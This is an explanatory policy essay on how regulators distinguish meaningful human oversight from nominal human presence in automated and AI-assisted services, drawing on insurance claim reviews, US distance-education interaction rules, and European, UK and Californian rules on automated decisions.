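# How regulators can tell genuine human oversight from nominal human presence in AI-mediated services

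## Why the law asks for a person, and why a person in name only is attractive

Many laws require a person to take part when software teaches a student, screens an applicant, diagnoses a patient or decides a claim. In the United States, online colleges can draw freely on federal student aid only if instructors interact with their students. Data-protection law in the European Union and the United Kingdom gives people extra rights against decisions in which no human played a real part. Many US states require an insurer's doctor to look at a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. Providers can often satisfy these rules with a person who does almost nothing, and regulators struggled to detect this decades before modern AI.

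In March 2023, Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, reporting for the news organisation ProPublica, described internal records of a system that let doctors at the American health insurer Cigna refuse claims on medical grounds without opening the patient's file. Over two months of 2022, the doctors refused more than 300,000 requests for payment this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One medical director refused roughly 60,000 claims in a single month. Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them* repeats what a former Cigna doctor told the reporters, "We literally click and submit"; fifty refusals took about ten seconds. Two Cigna members have since sued in a federal court in California. According to The Hospitalist, they say that state rules entitled them to a "thorough, fair, and objective" review, while Cigna says that it uses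 the technology to verify coding.

On paper, these refusals had the qualified doctor's decision that the rules require. Many of them may have been correct, which the timing figures don't measure. But nobody can judge a patient's medical need in 1.2 seconds with the file closed, so the doctors can have added very little to the software's output. A state inspector reading a refusal would have seen the same doctor's name whether the doctor had spent twenty minutes on the case or one second. The average became public only because reporters obtained the company's internal records.

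Nominal presence means that a provider names, employs or logs a person as taking part, but the person has little or no effect on the service or decision. Human involvement is the neutral term for any part a person plays in a service or decision that software also helps to deliver. Laws call that involvement "meaningful" when it can affect the result. Regulators find this difficult to check because a person's contribution, unlike their presence, mostly produces no paperwork.

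### Providing the service and checking the machine

Laws put the required person in one of two roles. In the first, the person provides the service, as a teacher or therapist does, and software at most assists. In the second, a machine produces a decision or recommendation and a person, the reviewer, checks it before or after it takes effect, as a loan officer does with a credit score or an insurer's doctor does with a flagged claim. Human oversight is broader than review. It means monitoring an automated system and having the power to correct or stop it, and reviewing individual outputs is one way to do that.

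Nominal presence looks different in the two roles. A teacher's work is a large part of what a student pays for, so somebody could in principle detect its absence by counting essays without comments or questions without replies. For legal purposes, software cannot replace that work. The University of Michigan advises its staff that automatic grading does not count as interaction with an instructor, even if an instructor wrote the feedback in advance, and that feedback from generative AI does not count either. A college that wants to spend less on teaching therefore still needs to name a person. It can usually name the instructor of record, who is officially responsible for the course regardless of who or what does the daily teaching.

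A reviewer who does nothing leaves no such gap, because the right response to a correct output is to approve it. Suppose a system makes 2 mistakes in 100 cases. A perfect reviewer approves 98 outputs and changes 2. A reviewer who approves everything unread leaves the same record in 98 of the 100 cases. An inspector who pulled ten of those files at random would have about an 80% chance of drawing neither mistake, and would then see no difference between the two reviewers.

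Attempts to get around this problem often use two measurements. One is the override rate, the share of machine outputs that a reviewer changes or rejects. On its own, a rate near zero could mean either that the machine is very good or that the reviewer is idle. The other uses seeded cases, which are cases with known errors that a tester mixes in with the real ones to see whether the reviewer catches them. Neither requires an assumption of bad faith, and there may be none. People tend to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong, a tendency called automation bias. Even a competent reviewer with plenty of time for each case may therefore do little more than sign off on the machine's output.

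### From correspondence schools to the 1992 limits

The American rule about teaching has the longest history of these requirements. It began with correspondence courses, in which a school mails out materials and students work through them largely alone. In December 1945 Congress allowed veterans to spend their GI Bill education benefits on such courses. *The Cautionary Tale of Correspondence Schools* (Whitman, 2018) follows the consequences over half a century. Whitman, a former chief speechwriter to the education secretary Arne Duncan, argues openly for strict regulation, but the figures come largely from government inquiries. Of the 286,000 veterans who trained by correspondence in the first five and a half years of the GI Bill, 10.7 percent completed their courses. In 1972 congressional auditors found that three quarters of veterans on correspondence courses did not finish, and that only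 6 percent of those sampled found work in the field they had studied.

By then correspondence schools were also getting public money through federally guaranteed student loans. One of them, Advance Schools, grew from 2,700 students in 1969 to 80,000 in 1974. At its peak it had about 1,400 salespeople and 35 instructors.

The Famous Writers School is a clear example of nominal human presence. It advertised fifteen well-known authors as its "Guiding Faculty" and implied that they would take a personal hand in students' work. In 1970 the journalist Jessica Mitford found that none of the fifteen taught at the school or read anything students sent in. The school had 55 instructors for 65,000 students. Each student was supposed to submit 24 assignments over three years, which makes 520,000 assignments a year, or about 9,500 per instructor. At an hour per assignment, each instructor would have needed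 more than the 8,760 hours in a year.

The school could make money because about 90 percent of its students dropped out. One of the fifteen authors, the poet Phyllis McGinley, told Mitford, "We couldn't make any money if all the students finished." Whitman cites several studies from the period to show that relying on dropouts was ordinary business practice. George Arnstein, of a federal advisory council on education, judged in 1974 that correspondence schools would almost certainly lose money if they had to read and mark every lesson they had sold. Students had typically committed to the fee at the outset, so a student who gave up cost the school nothing more.

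Private oversight did little to stop this. A college needs approval from an accreditor, a private body recognised by the US Department of Education, before it can receive federal student aid. The National Home Study Council accredited correspondence schools, including the Famous Writers School. The council, which preferred long contracts, withdrew the school's accreditation in 1972, by Whitman's account, after the school had begun letting students pay lesson by lesson.

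Congress tried narrower remedies first. In 1974 it required career courses for veterans to place at least half of their graduates in relevant jobs, but the Veterans Administration let the schools decide which graduates to count. In 1976 it stopped correspondence schools from acting as lenders of guaranteed student loans. Abuses continued across the for-profit sector, and in 1990 a Senate subcommittee under Sam Nunn heard nearly fifty witnesses over eight days, according to The Century Foundation, a think tank. In 1991 Lamar Alexander, the Republican education secretary, told Congress that his department generally supported ending aid for correspondence courses.

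Congress limited correspondence courses in the 1992 amendments to the Higher Education Act, Title IV of which governs federal student aid, the grants and loans on which most colleges depend. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Conference Report 102-630* traces the limit on courses to the Senate's bill, with the House giving way. Congress re-enacted the limits in 1998, in *P.L. 105-244*, and they remain in the U.S. Code. A college is not an eligible institution if it "offers more than 50 percent of such institution's courses by correspondence" or "enrolls 50 percent or more of the institution's students in correspondence courses". It may therefore offer exactly half of its courses by correspondence, but it may not enroll exactly half of its students in them. The Congressional Research Service's *Institutional Eligibility for Participation in Title IV Student Financial Aid Programs* (2019)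 gives both limits correctly, while many popular summaries put both at "more than 50 percent". Certain vocational institutions are exempt, and the education secretary may waive the limit on students for a degree-granting college that shows good cause.

A college that crosses either line loses federal aid for everything it teaches, including its classroom courses.

### Online colleges, 2006 and 2008

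*Public Law 102-325* (1992) also covered teaching by "telecommunications", which at the time meant television, audio and computer links. Students working towards a degree on such courses did not count as correspondence students unless the college's telecommunications and correspondence courses together made up at least half of all its courses. A college with 40 classroom courses and 60 online courses would have been ineligible, because its online courses counted as correspondence and made up 60 percent of the total. The law therefore treated a fully online university as a correspondence school, however much its instructors taught.

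As the internet spread, this looked more and more arbitrary. GAO (2002), the audit office of Congress, pointed out that lawmakers had written the restrictions when correspondence schools provided most distance education, and that distance education was now entering the mainstream. Congress had already set up an experiment, the Distance Education Demonstration Program, which exempted a small group of colleges from the restrictions starting in July 1999. The eight original participants with complete data grew from 7,930 distance students in 1998–99 to 63,350 in 2003–04.

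The U.S. Department of Education's *Third Report to Congress on the Distance Education Demonstration Program* (2005) recommended abolishing the 50 percent limits, at an estimated cost of $697 million over ten years. Officials concluded that the risk to public money depended more on a college's integrity than on how it taught. The evidence for this was weaker than the recommendation suggests. The Department found no link between distance education and loan default, but the participants' data on retention and completion were too inconsistent to compare, and completion was where the correspondence schools had failed.

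In the same document, which is the source of the phrase "regular and substantive interaction", the Department predicted nominal presence in some detail before the rule existed. Officials saw that, once the limits no longer applied to online courses, a correspondence school could escape them under the old definition of telecommunications by adding "even a very limited amount of e-mail contact between students and a grader". They expected nearly every correspondence school in the country to do so, and therefore proposed that a course should qualify only if its technology supported regular and substantive interaction between students and the instructor.

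Congress took the advice in two stages. Republican leaders wanted the limits gone, while many college lobbyists opposed the change, as Inside Higher Ed reported at the time. In a budget act signed in February 2006 and effective that July, Congress kept both limits for correspondence courses but excluded "courses offered by telecommunications" from the count. In August 2008 it added a definition of distance education, which appears in the U.S. Code's *Additional definitions*. Under this definition, a distance course uses technology for two purposes: to teach people who are not in the same place as their teacher, and to support "regular and substantive interaction" between them. The interaction can be live or delayed. (The drafting was untidy. In 2008 Congress also deleted the definition of telecommunications on which the 2006 exclusion relies, and the exclusion still refers to it.)

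So whether the money is paid now depends on whether a course counts as distance education or as a correspondence course, and the difference between them is interaction. Federal regulations, reproduced on College of the Desert's *Federal Regulations* page, describe a correspondence course as one where interaction is limited, is not regular and substantive, and is mostly started by the student. But Congress did not say how often interaction must happen to be "regular", what makes it "substantive", or who counts as an instructor, and the Department gave no full definition until 2020. Read literally, the statute requires only that the technology support interaction, not that any interaction take place.

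New America's *After Intervention*, a chapter of Whitman's history, attributes rapid growth in online enrolment to the 2006 change. It reports fewer than 50,000 exclusively online students nationwide in 2003 and 435,000 at eleven for-profit companies by the start of the 2008–09 school year. The growth was real, but the 2003 figure looks too low. The Department counted 223,404 distance students in 2003–04 at seven colleges in the second group of the demonstration programme. The definitions may differ, but much of the expansion had evidently happened under waivers before Congress changed the law. By 2008, aid for several hundred thousand students depended on three words that Congress had not explained.

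### The data-protection rule

European data law reached a similar position, although its drafters started from the opposite worry, about machines judging people. The 1995 Data Protection Directive gave individuals a right not to be subject to certain significant decisions based solely on automated processing, and the General Data Protection Regulation, which replaced the directive in 2018, kept that approach. In UK and EU data law, a solely automated decision is one taken about a person without meaningful human involvement. The restrictions apply only to such decisions, so a decision with enough human involvement falls outside them.

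Under Britain's *Data Protection Act 2018*, as amended, when police and other law-enforcement bodies take a solely automated decision with a serious adverse effect on someone, they must tell that person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. If the decision draws on sensitive data, they may not fully automate it without explicit consent or legal authority. None of these provisions applies if human involvement in the decision counts as meaningful.

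Parliament used the word "meaningful" to exclude rubber-stamping. But the organisation is the first to classify its own decisions, and the people affected see little of how it reached them. If it wrongly treats a nominal reviewer as a meaningful one, those people are worse off than with no reviewer at all. They get no real human judgment, and they lose the rights to demand human intervention and contest the outcome, which they would have had if the decision had been openly automated.

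### What presence is worth, and what involvement costs

Human presence helps a college qualify for aid, removes duties under data law, and makes a refusal by an insurer like Cigna look lawful. The benefit can be very large compared with the size of the task. The college in the earlier example offers 60 of its 100 courses online. Since 2006 those courses have not counted against it, provided they are distance education. If federal auditors find that instructors barely interacted with the students, the online courses become correspondence courses. Correspondence courses then make up 60 percent of the total, and the college loses aid for its 40 classroom courses too. The college therefore has a strong incentive to be able to show an instructor for each course.

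Putting a person's name on a service costs little, because one name can cover any number of students or decisions. Real involvement takes paid hours, which increase with every student and case. If Cigna's doctors had spent five minutes on each of those 300,000 claims, the work would have taken 25,000 hours instead of 100, or about twelve doctors working full time for a year. The gap in cost widens as software does more, because the automated work gets cheaper while doctors and teachers must still be paid their usual wages.

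Competition makes it worse, because a college that pays instructors to read and answer students' work has to recruit against colleges that don't, and applicants can't easily tell them apart before they enrol. A provider can also drift toward nominal oversight without intending to cheat. It can appoint a qualified person in good faith and then raise that person's caseload a little each year, and nothing a regulator would see in the file would change.

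## The view that the law should list the acts that count

If an inspector can't see how much a person contributed, the law could list acts the person must perform, and the inspector could check for those. A teacher would have to mark work, answer questions or lead a discussion, and a course without enough of this would not qualify. The fullest example of such a list is the US Department of Education's definition of regular and substantive interaction. Negotiators agreed on it in 2019, the Department issued it in September 2020, and it took effect in July 2021.

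Before then, colleges had to work out the rule from audits. In 2016 Van Davis and Russ Poulin reviewed the Department's letters and its findings against individual colleges, and identified four tests that auditors seemed to apply: the instructor had to start the contact, it had to be fairly frequent and predictable, it had to be academic, and the instructor had to meet the accreditor's standards. Poulin's organisation, WCET, which represents colleges that teach online, complained that these expectations shifted a little with each audit. Davis and Poulin's article was the most-read item on WCET's blog in 2017.

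### The 2019 negotiations

The U.S. Department of Education must negotiate its student-aid rules with the groups they affect before it proposes them. If the negotiators don't reach full agreement, it may write the rule itself. The department's *Accreditation and Innovation Negotiated Rulemaking Committee 2019* (2019) lists college financial-aid officers and legal-aid lawyers for students among the committee's members. A subcommittee on distance learning prepared the text on interaction.

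The Department's January draft would have let accreditors decide for themselves what counted as distance education, according to Fredman and Walter, reporting for the financial-aid officers' association NASFAA. Fredman wrote that some negotiators were nervous about giving accreditors that much room. By March the subcommittee had moved to a list of activities, and the full committee reached consensus on 3 April, according to CHEA's *USDE Publishes Proposed Accreditation Regulations* (2019). Dowd and Poulin, who had followed the talks for WCET, were surprised that every negotiator had agreed on every issue.

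Some negotiators may have agreed to the text without liking it. According to New America's *Everything You Never Wanted to Know*, the Department warned them that the White House would impose something worse if they failed to agree. In the final rule, the U.S. Department of Education's *Distance Education and Innovation* (2020), officials denied any impropriety and said they had compromised "countless times". They kept the definition almost word for word after 238 parties commented on the wider package.

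### What makes interaction substantive

Under the text in the eCFR's *Definitions*, the government's online edition of the regulations as of June 2026, substantive interaction means engaging students in teaching, learning and assessment on the content they are studying. It must also include at least two of these five activities:

- direct instruction
- assessing a student's coursework or giving feedback on it
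- giving information or answering questions about the content
- leading a group discussion of the content
- any other teaching activity that the accreditor approves

The Department first suggested that contact need only relate to the subject matter under discussion, according to JD Supra, a legal news site. Negotiators objected that this left out teaching, and several wanted to be sure that administrative check-ins would not be enough. They chose four traditional teaching tasks and added the fifth item for other methods that might prove equally effective. According to the Department's April 2020 proposal, they asked for two activities so that a course could not qualify on "a single limited form of interaction".

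Each course must include the two activities, but the Department set no order or frequency for them. One live class and one marked essay in fifteen weeks would apparently satisfy this part of the definition. The Department also rejected a commenter's proposal to make direct instruction compulsory.

Colleges still wanted to know what the items meant. In reply to questions from WCET, the U.S. Department of Education (2022) said that direct instruction means live teaching, with instructor and student online and communicating at the same time. WCET had expected the term to cover some delayed exchanges too. The Department also said that a grade counts only if the instructor evaluates the work and gives the student specific feedback on it. When WCET asked about instructors who open an online discussion and don't return until it is time to grade it, the Department said only that this depended on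 the circumstances.

### What makes it regular

Frequency caused more trouble. The Department proposed one substantive interaction a week in courses worth three or more credits, and one every two weeks in courses worth fewer. The subcommittee rejected this and any other fixed quota because online courses vary so much. Some members expected a quota to produce busywork, such as unnecessary check-ins or blog posts written only to meet it. One member suggested tying the number of contacts to credits and course length, but the Department had already tried to draft such a formula and found it too complicated.

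The final text instead requires the college to offer opportunities for substantive interaction on a "predictable and scheduled basis", in proportion to the length and content of the course. The college must also monitor each student's engagement and success, and make an instructor responsible for contacting the student promptly and proactively when the monitoring shows a need or the student asks.

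The subcommittee had joined these with "or", with self-paced courses in mind, where students move on when they have mastered the material and a timetable makes little sense. The full committee changed the word to "and". One negotiator told WCET that "or" could have started a race to the bottom in quality. Many commenters asked the Department to restore "or", and some argued that colleges lacked the technology to monitor everyone. The Department answered that looking at students' assignments or quiz results would be enough, and that teachers had monitored students this way since before the internet.

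The word "opportunity" weakens the first requirement considerably. An instructor who is available in an online chat at a set time each week meets it even if no student ever comes. In 2014 the Department said that "wholly optional" contact did not count. It now reasons that colleges cannot guarantee attendance, and that a college teaching in a classroom has also done its job once it has offered the class. The Department declined one commenter's request to delete "the opportunity" and "when needed" so that every student would get contact whether or not they sought it.

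### Who counts as an instructor

An instructor is someone who is responsible for delivering course content and meets the qualifications that the college's accreditor sets. This definition arose from a dispute about colleges that split the teaching job, so that one person presents the material, another answers questions and a third marks the work. Western Governors University split the job this way, and federal auditors refused in 2017 to count some of its staff as instructors.

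The Department proposed to recognise an "instructional team" with at least one subject expert. Negotiators could not agree on how much of the contact with students the expert had to handle personally. Some wanted the expert to have primary responsibility, with colleagues referring students who had problems. Others replied that software increasingly did the referring. Consumer advocates feared that students would end up with unqualified staff, or with nobody. NCAN, a network of groups that help students get to college, argued that the rule's whole purpose was contact with a live subject expert. WCET (2019) reported that the subcommittee settled on "content expert". The full committee replaced that term with responsibility for delivering content, which excludes people who only advise students on enrolment or technical matters.

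The wording "instructor or instructors" still permits teams. An accreditor may accept a less experienced instructor if an experienced instructor of record is responsible for the course. Two commenters wanted colleges with several instructors to tell students which one was the instructor of record, but the Department didn't adopt the suggestion. The list is therefore much more specific about the acts than about the people who perform them. Accreditors decide who is qualified, and an accreditor had approved the Famous Writers School.

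### Software and AI

One commenter asked in 2020 whether a college could meet the rule with no human engagement, by letting software assess students and answer their questions. The Department answered that only individuals who deliver course content and meet the accreditor's qualifications can supply the required interaction. Colleges may use artificial intelligence and adaptive software, which adjusts the material to each student's answers, but students' exchanges with these tools don't count.

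The same regulations do count an interactive tutorial with a machine as "academic engagement", which colleges use, for example, to establish when a student stopped attending. An hour with an AI tutor can therefore show that the student took part in the course, but not that the college taught it. In the same document, officials wrote that such tools might give students better support than a large lecture course does.

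In its 2022 letter, the Department applied this reasoning to marking. It wrote that automated feedback based on a programmed response is not substantive because the student is interacting with "a computer, not an instructor". WCET summed up the position for colleges in 2024 by saying that AI may add to an instructor's work but may not replace the instructor. AACC, a community college in Maryland, begins its guidelines for online teaching by reminding staff of the interaction rule as they experiment with AI. The guidelines have been mandatory since August 2024.

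More recent federal statements on AI deal with grants. Campus Technology's *ED Issues Guidance on the Use of Federal Grant Funds* (2025) reported that in July 2025 the U.S. Department of Education told schools and colleges they could spend federal grant money on AI, including AI-enhanced tutoring. The Department added that such uses must comply with existing statutes and regulations. In April 2026 it made AI a priority for grant competitions. Bailey (2026) points out in *The US Department of Education Just Finalized Its AI in Education Priority* that this priority is neither a regulation nor a mandate. A college might therefore pay for an AI tutor with a federal grant and still be unable to count the tutoring under the interaction rule.

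The exclusion of AI is fairly secure. A later administration could withdraw the 2022 letter, but the regulation itself defines an instructor as an "individual", and the statute requires interaction between students and the instructor. Neither the 2020 statement nor the letter directly covers an instructor who sends students AI-written comments. Under the letter's wording, that feedback should count only if the instructor has evaluated the work.

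### A worked example

Suppose a college offers a fifteen-week online statistics course. Students work through it at their own pace, software grades every exercise, and an AI tutor answers questions at any hour. The instructor, whom the accreditor would accept as qualified, messages everyone each Monday to remind them of the deadlines.

The internet is an acceptable medium, and the instructor qualifies if the college has made her responsible for delivering the content. The course meets none of the other requirements, so it is a correspondence course. No instructor is involved in the grading or tutoring, and a message reminding students of deadlines isn't about statistics, so the course has none of the five activities. The message is predictable, but it gives students no scheduled chance to discuss the material. The software may record who is struggling, but no instructor has to act on that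 information.

The Department removed self-pacing from its description of correspondence courses because it looks at the level of interaction instead. An early guide, WCET's *Regular & Substantive Interaction*, treated self-pacing as a warning sign.

The table adds one change at a time and keeps the earlier ones. The Department judges real courses case by case, so the results show how the rule would probably apply.

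| Change to the course | Activities that count | Scheduled opportunity | Monitoring and contact | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | No | No | Correspondence |
| The Monday message explains the week's hardest idea | 1 | Doubtful | No | Correspondence |
| The instructor writes specific comments on two assignments per student | 2 | Doubtful | No | Correspondence |
| She holds a video office hour every Wednesday | 2 | Yes | No | Correspondence |
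| She checks quiz results and promptly contacts students who fall behind | 2 | Yes | Yes | Distance education |

The finished course could include less of this and still pass. The Wednesday office hour satisfies the scheduling requirement even if nobody comes. She could probably hold it every two weeks or even monthly, since the Department accepts longer intervals in self-paced courses.

Other changes would disqualify the course. If the college lets the AI tutor contact the students who fall behind, no instructor does what the monitoring clause requires. If an invitation to email at any time replaces the office hour, only the Monday message remains on the schedule, and a course that relies solely on students to start the contact is a correspondence course. If software writes the comments on assignments and the instructor releases them unread, the feedback no longer counts. The course then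 probably has only one of the listed activities, because explaining an idea in a message and answering questions in an office hour are the same item on the list. (If students come to the office hour and she teaches them live, that might count as direct instruction.) This last version could look the same as the one that passes, both to the students and to an inspector reading the files.

### The case for a list

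The best argument for listing the acts is fair notice. A college that misjudges the rule can lose all its federal aid, and imposing that penalty under an undefined phrase is hard to defend. In its April 2020 proposal, the Department also said that the phrase's vagueness had complicated the resolution of audits and deterred some colleges from trying new teaching methods.

A list is also easy to check. An inspector can read a syllabus, confirm that the office hours are on the timetable, and open ten students' assignments to look for comments, all without judging whether the teaching was any good. This matters especially here because the law that created the Department forbids it to regulate the academic quality of programmes, so a rule about acts may be close to the limit of what it can write.

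The third argument is that a list treats colleges equally, because the same five activities count whether or not a college teaches live. In WCET's view, auditors previously judged online courses against face-to-face teaching, which put unfamiliar formats at a disadvantage whatever their merits.

The actual definition achieves only part of this. In its 2022 letter, the Department answered nine questions about interaction. It gave definite answers to the four on office hours, direct instruction, automated grading and proof of an accreditor's approval. It left the other five, including what "promptly and proactively" means, to accreditors, to colleges or to the facts of each case. Two colleges with identical courses could also get different results, because one accreditor might approve an activity or a type of instructor that another would not. These are faults in this particular list, and a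 more detailed one could fix some of them, though the negotiators' experience with the weekly quota suggests that colleges would resist.

### Thin compliance and the monitoring duty

A more basic objection is that a person can perform every act on the list and contribute almost nothing. The Department acknowledged that scheduled contact had in the past led to "perfunctory mandatory phone calls". This is easier because colleges can choose among the activities, and some take the same time however many students enrol. An instructor who spends an hour a week on a live lecture with an open chat and another hour on a message about the content has covered two activities in 30 hours over the term, whether there are 300 students or 3,000. The lecture also counts as the scheduled opportunity. Ten minutes of comments on each of two assignments would take 100 hours for 300 students and 1,000 hours for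 3,000, so a college that wants to save money will choose the lecture and the message.

AI also makes specific feedback easy to produce. Such feedback used to be reasonable evidence that someone had read the essay, since nobody could write it otherwise. A language model can now write a relevant paragraph on every essay in the course within minutes, and the instructor can send it under her own name. The 2022 letter would exclude this feedback if she had not evaluated the work, but the inspector sees only the comments and can't tell from them whether she did.

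Defenders of the definition can point to the monitoring duty. When WCET argued for "or" in 2019, it said that "promptly" and "proactively" set a standard that "bad actors" could not meet. This duty is probably harder to fake, because a college can write fifteen Monday messages before the course begins but can't know in advance which students will get stuck or on what. An inspector can pick ten students who failed a quiz or stopped working in week four and check what the instructor did for each of them in week five. A message to the whole class would not show that the instructor had responded to those students. The work also grows with enrolment. If one student in five needs twenty minutes of help during the term, a course with 3,000 students needs 200 hours of help.

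The duty's effect depends on inspection, though, and the Department has not committed to inspecting in this way. It doesn't expect colleges to document every contact. It has said it will look for policies directing instructors to monitor students, and for regular evaluation of whether instructors do so. A college could have both and still neglect the ten students.

Even an inspector who did check those students would have trouble telling whether the instructor or an AI had written to them. The software that grades the quizzes records who failed and on which questions. It can pass this to a language model, which can promptly write each student a friendly, accurate message about the right topic and send it from the instructor's account. To find out whether the instructor had any part in it, the inspector would have to ask her about the student.

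## The view that the law should define the reviewer's power, knowledge and time

Data-protection and AI laws mostly set requirements for the reviewer and leave open the steps of the review. The reviewer must be able to change the result, understand the system well enough to doubt it, and have the relevant information. A loan officer, for example, may phone the applicant, reread the file or do neither, but must have been able to reach a different answer from the software's and, under most of these laws, must have considered doing so.

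Laws use the description of the reviewer in two ways. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), UK law and California's privacy rules, a decision is exempt from the special rules on automated decisions if its reviewer meets the description, so firms have a reason to claim that their reviewers do. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems and offers no exemption in return.

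### The 2018 European guidelines and the Dutch guidance

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In guidelines finalised in February 2018, the EU's data-protection authorities, then meeting as the Article 29 Working Party, wrote that a firm cannot escape Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". They thereby rejected a literal reading, under which a clerk's click on each decision would be enough to avoid the article. Under the guidelines, a decision is still solely automated if an employee routinely applies the software's profiles without any actual influence on the result. Oversight has to be more than a "token gesture", so the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

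Firms must already assess the risks of sensitive or large-scale processing before they begin, and the authorities also told them to record in that assessment how much human involvement there is and at what stage. That record describes a plan, so it doesn't show what a reviewer did in a particular case.

The Dutch data-protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, covered working conditions in more detail in guidance first issued for comment in March 2025. It grouped its questions under people, technology and design, process, and governance. In its view, a competent reviewer with full authority may still add nothing if they work under time pressure or use a screen that makes the software's answer hard to question.

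Under the GDPR, these duties fall on the organisation that takes the decision, whether or not it built the software. Hennis (2026) makes this point about Uber in *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp*. Uber's automated decisions led to a fine of €825 million, according to Rijo (2026) in *Explaining automated decision-making*.

### Britain's Article 22A

The UK inherited Article 22 when it left the EU and has since replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR. Parliament inserted these through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and they took effect on 5 February 2026. Article 22A makes "meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision" the explicit test. Anyone applying it must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using software to evaluate a person from their data.

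Parliament put the word "meaningful" into the law without defining it, much as Congress did with "regular and substantive" in 2008. Unlike Congress, it gave ministers the power to clarify the term. Under the parallel provisions for the police in the *Data Protection Act 2018*, the Secretary of State may declare by regulation, with Parliament's approval, that certain kinds of case do or do not have meaningful human involvement. The definition matters because the police may withhold the usual safeguards for reasons such as national security if they soon reconsider the decision with meaningful human involvement. In those cases the reviewer is the only protection left, and the person concerned may never learn that there was a decision to review.

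For now the detail comes from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data-protection regulator. ICO (2026) consulted on draft guidance from 31 March to 29 May. In the central chapter, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), it lists five things that a human in the process should do or have:

- assess the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
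- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision

The reviewer should meet these criteria for every decision about a person. Occasional spot checks are insufficient, because the unchecked decisions have no human involvement. The reviewer must also be involved before the organisation applies the decision. People who only enter the data don't count as reviewers, and neither do the system's designers, because their work ended before any individual case arose. In one ICO example that meets the standard, an HR manager gets an automatic alert about an employee's lateness, reviews the clocking-in data, and then decides to issue a warning.

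ICO documents use "must" for legal requirements and "should" for good practice, as Rijo (2026) mentions in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*. In the draft, human involvement "must" be active and "must" come before the decision takes effect. The draft uses "should" for the five criteria and for keeping a record of how the human took part. A firm with no record of its reviewers' work would therefore be ignoring the regulator's advice, but not necessarily breaking Article 22A.

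The guidance is still a draft. In July 2026 the ICO's *Technology* page scheduled the final version for winter 2026, and on 13 November, in *AdTech 3.0* (2026), the ICO still described its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. A statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions will follow. The law firm Burges Salmon, in *Automated decision making* (2026), reports that regulations in force since 12 May oblige the ICO to write one. The code will carry more weight than the guidance, because the ICO takes a statutory code into account when it enforces the law. It will also have to cover AI agents that act on someone's behalf, on which the ICO collected evidence until 20 November.

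The ICO considered being more precise. In its draft impact assessment, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), it compared four options. The most ambitious would have set out the stages of automation and said which levels of human involvement count as meaningful. The ICO rated this option equal to the one it chose on strategy, public confidence, risk and impact, and lower only on deliverability. The deliverability problems it described came mainly from a separate review of technical compliance measures that it had included in the same option. The assessment therefore contains no real argument against defining the levels, and the ICO left room to refine its approach in the statutory code.

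The cost estimates are also incomplete. The ICO puts the cost of reading the guidance at £111 per organisation, or about £4.9 million for the 44,000 businesses it thinks use automated decisions. It gives no figure for the hours reviewers would need to consider every case.

### California's three-part test

California's privacy rules contain the most compact definition. They apply to technology that replaces human decision-making or substantially replaces it, and the second phrase means using the technology's output to make a decision "without human involvement". Human involvement in turn has three parts, which the law firm Faegre Drinker quotes in *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, Cybersecurity Audits*. The reviewer must:

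- know how to interpret and use the output to make the decision
- review and analyse the output, and any other information relevant to making or changing the decision
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis

Another firm, Kegler Brown, explains that if any part of the test is not met, the decision counts as one made without human involvement. A business that uses such technology for a significant decision, such as hiring or lending, must then give people notice and, with some exceptions, a way to opt out. If a human takes part but falls short of the test, the notice must describe what that human does, according to the National Law Review. Businesses that already use the technology this way have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

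The California Privacy Protection Agency originally wanted its rules to depend less on the reviewer. Its November 2024 proposal also covered software whose output was a key factor in a human's decision, so a lender could not have avoided the rules simply by adding a competent person. After broad criticism, the agency narrowed the definition in May 2025, and its board adopted the rules that July. The *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* records that the agency also deleted language about evaluating the need for human involvement from its requirements for businesses' risk assessments. These changes made the three-part test more important, because a firm that passes it now avoids the rules on automated decisions altogether.

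### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the provider of a high-risk system and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Where appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversee it must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

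Article 14 does not generally require a person to look at each output before it takes effect. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with limited exemptions.

Under this division, each company can do its part without producing real oversight. A provider can build a clear screen with a working override button, and the deployer can put a trained person in front of it and give them far too many cases to review. Both could point to documents showing compliance. The deployer would have breached Article 26 only if "support" includes a manageable workload, which the Act doesn't specify.

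These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to move the start date to 2 December 2027 for recruitment and the other listed uses.

### The texts compared

| | Authority to change the result | Understanding of the system | Access to information | Enough time | Before the decision takes effect | Records |
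|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 European guidelines | Yes | "Competence" | All relevant data | Not mentioned | Implied | Degree and stage of involvement, in the risk assessment |
| Dutch guidance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, as time pressure | Implied | No special record; the GDPR's general duty to show compliance |
| UK Article 22A and draft guidance | Yes | Logic, outputs, limits and risks | Data and factors behind the decision | Not mentioned | Yes, a "must" | How the human took part, a "should" |
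| California | Yes | How to interpret and use the output | Any other relevant information | Not mentioned | Implied | None in the test itself |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Yes | Capacities and limits | Not mentioned | Not mentioned, unless "support" covers it | Only for biometric identification | Automatic system logs, kept at least six months |

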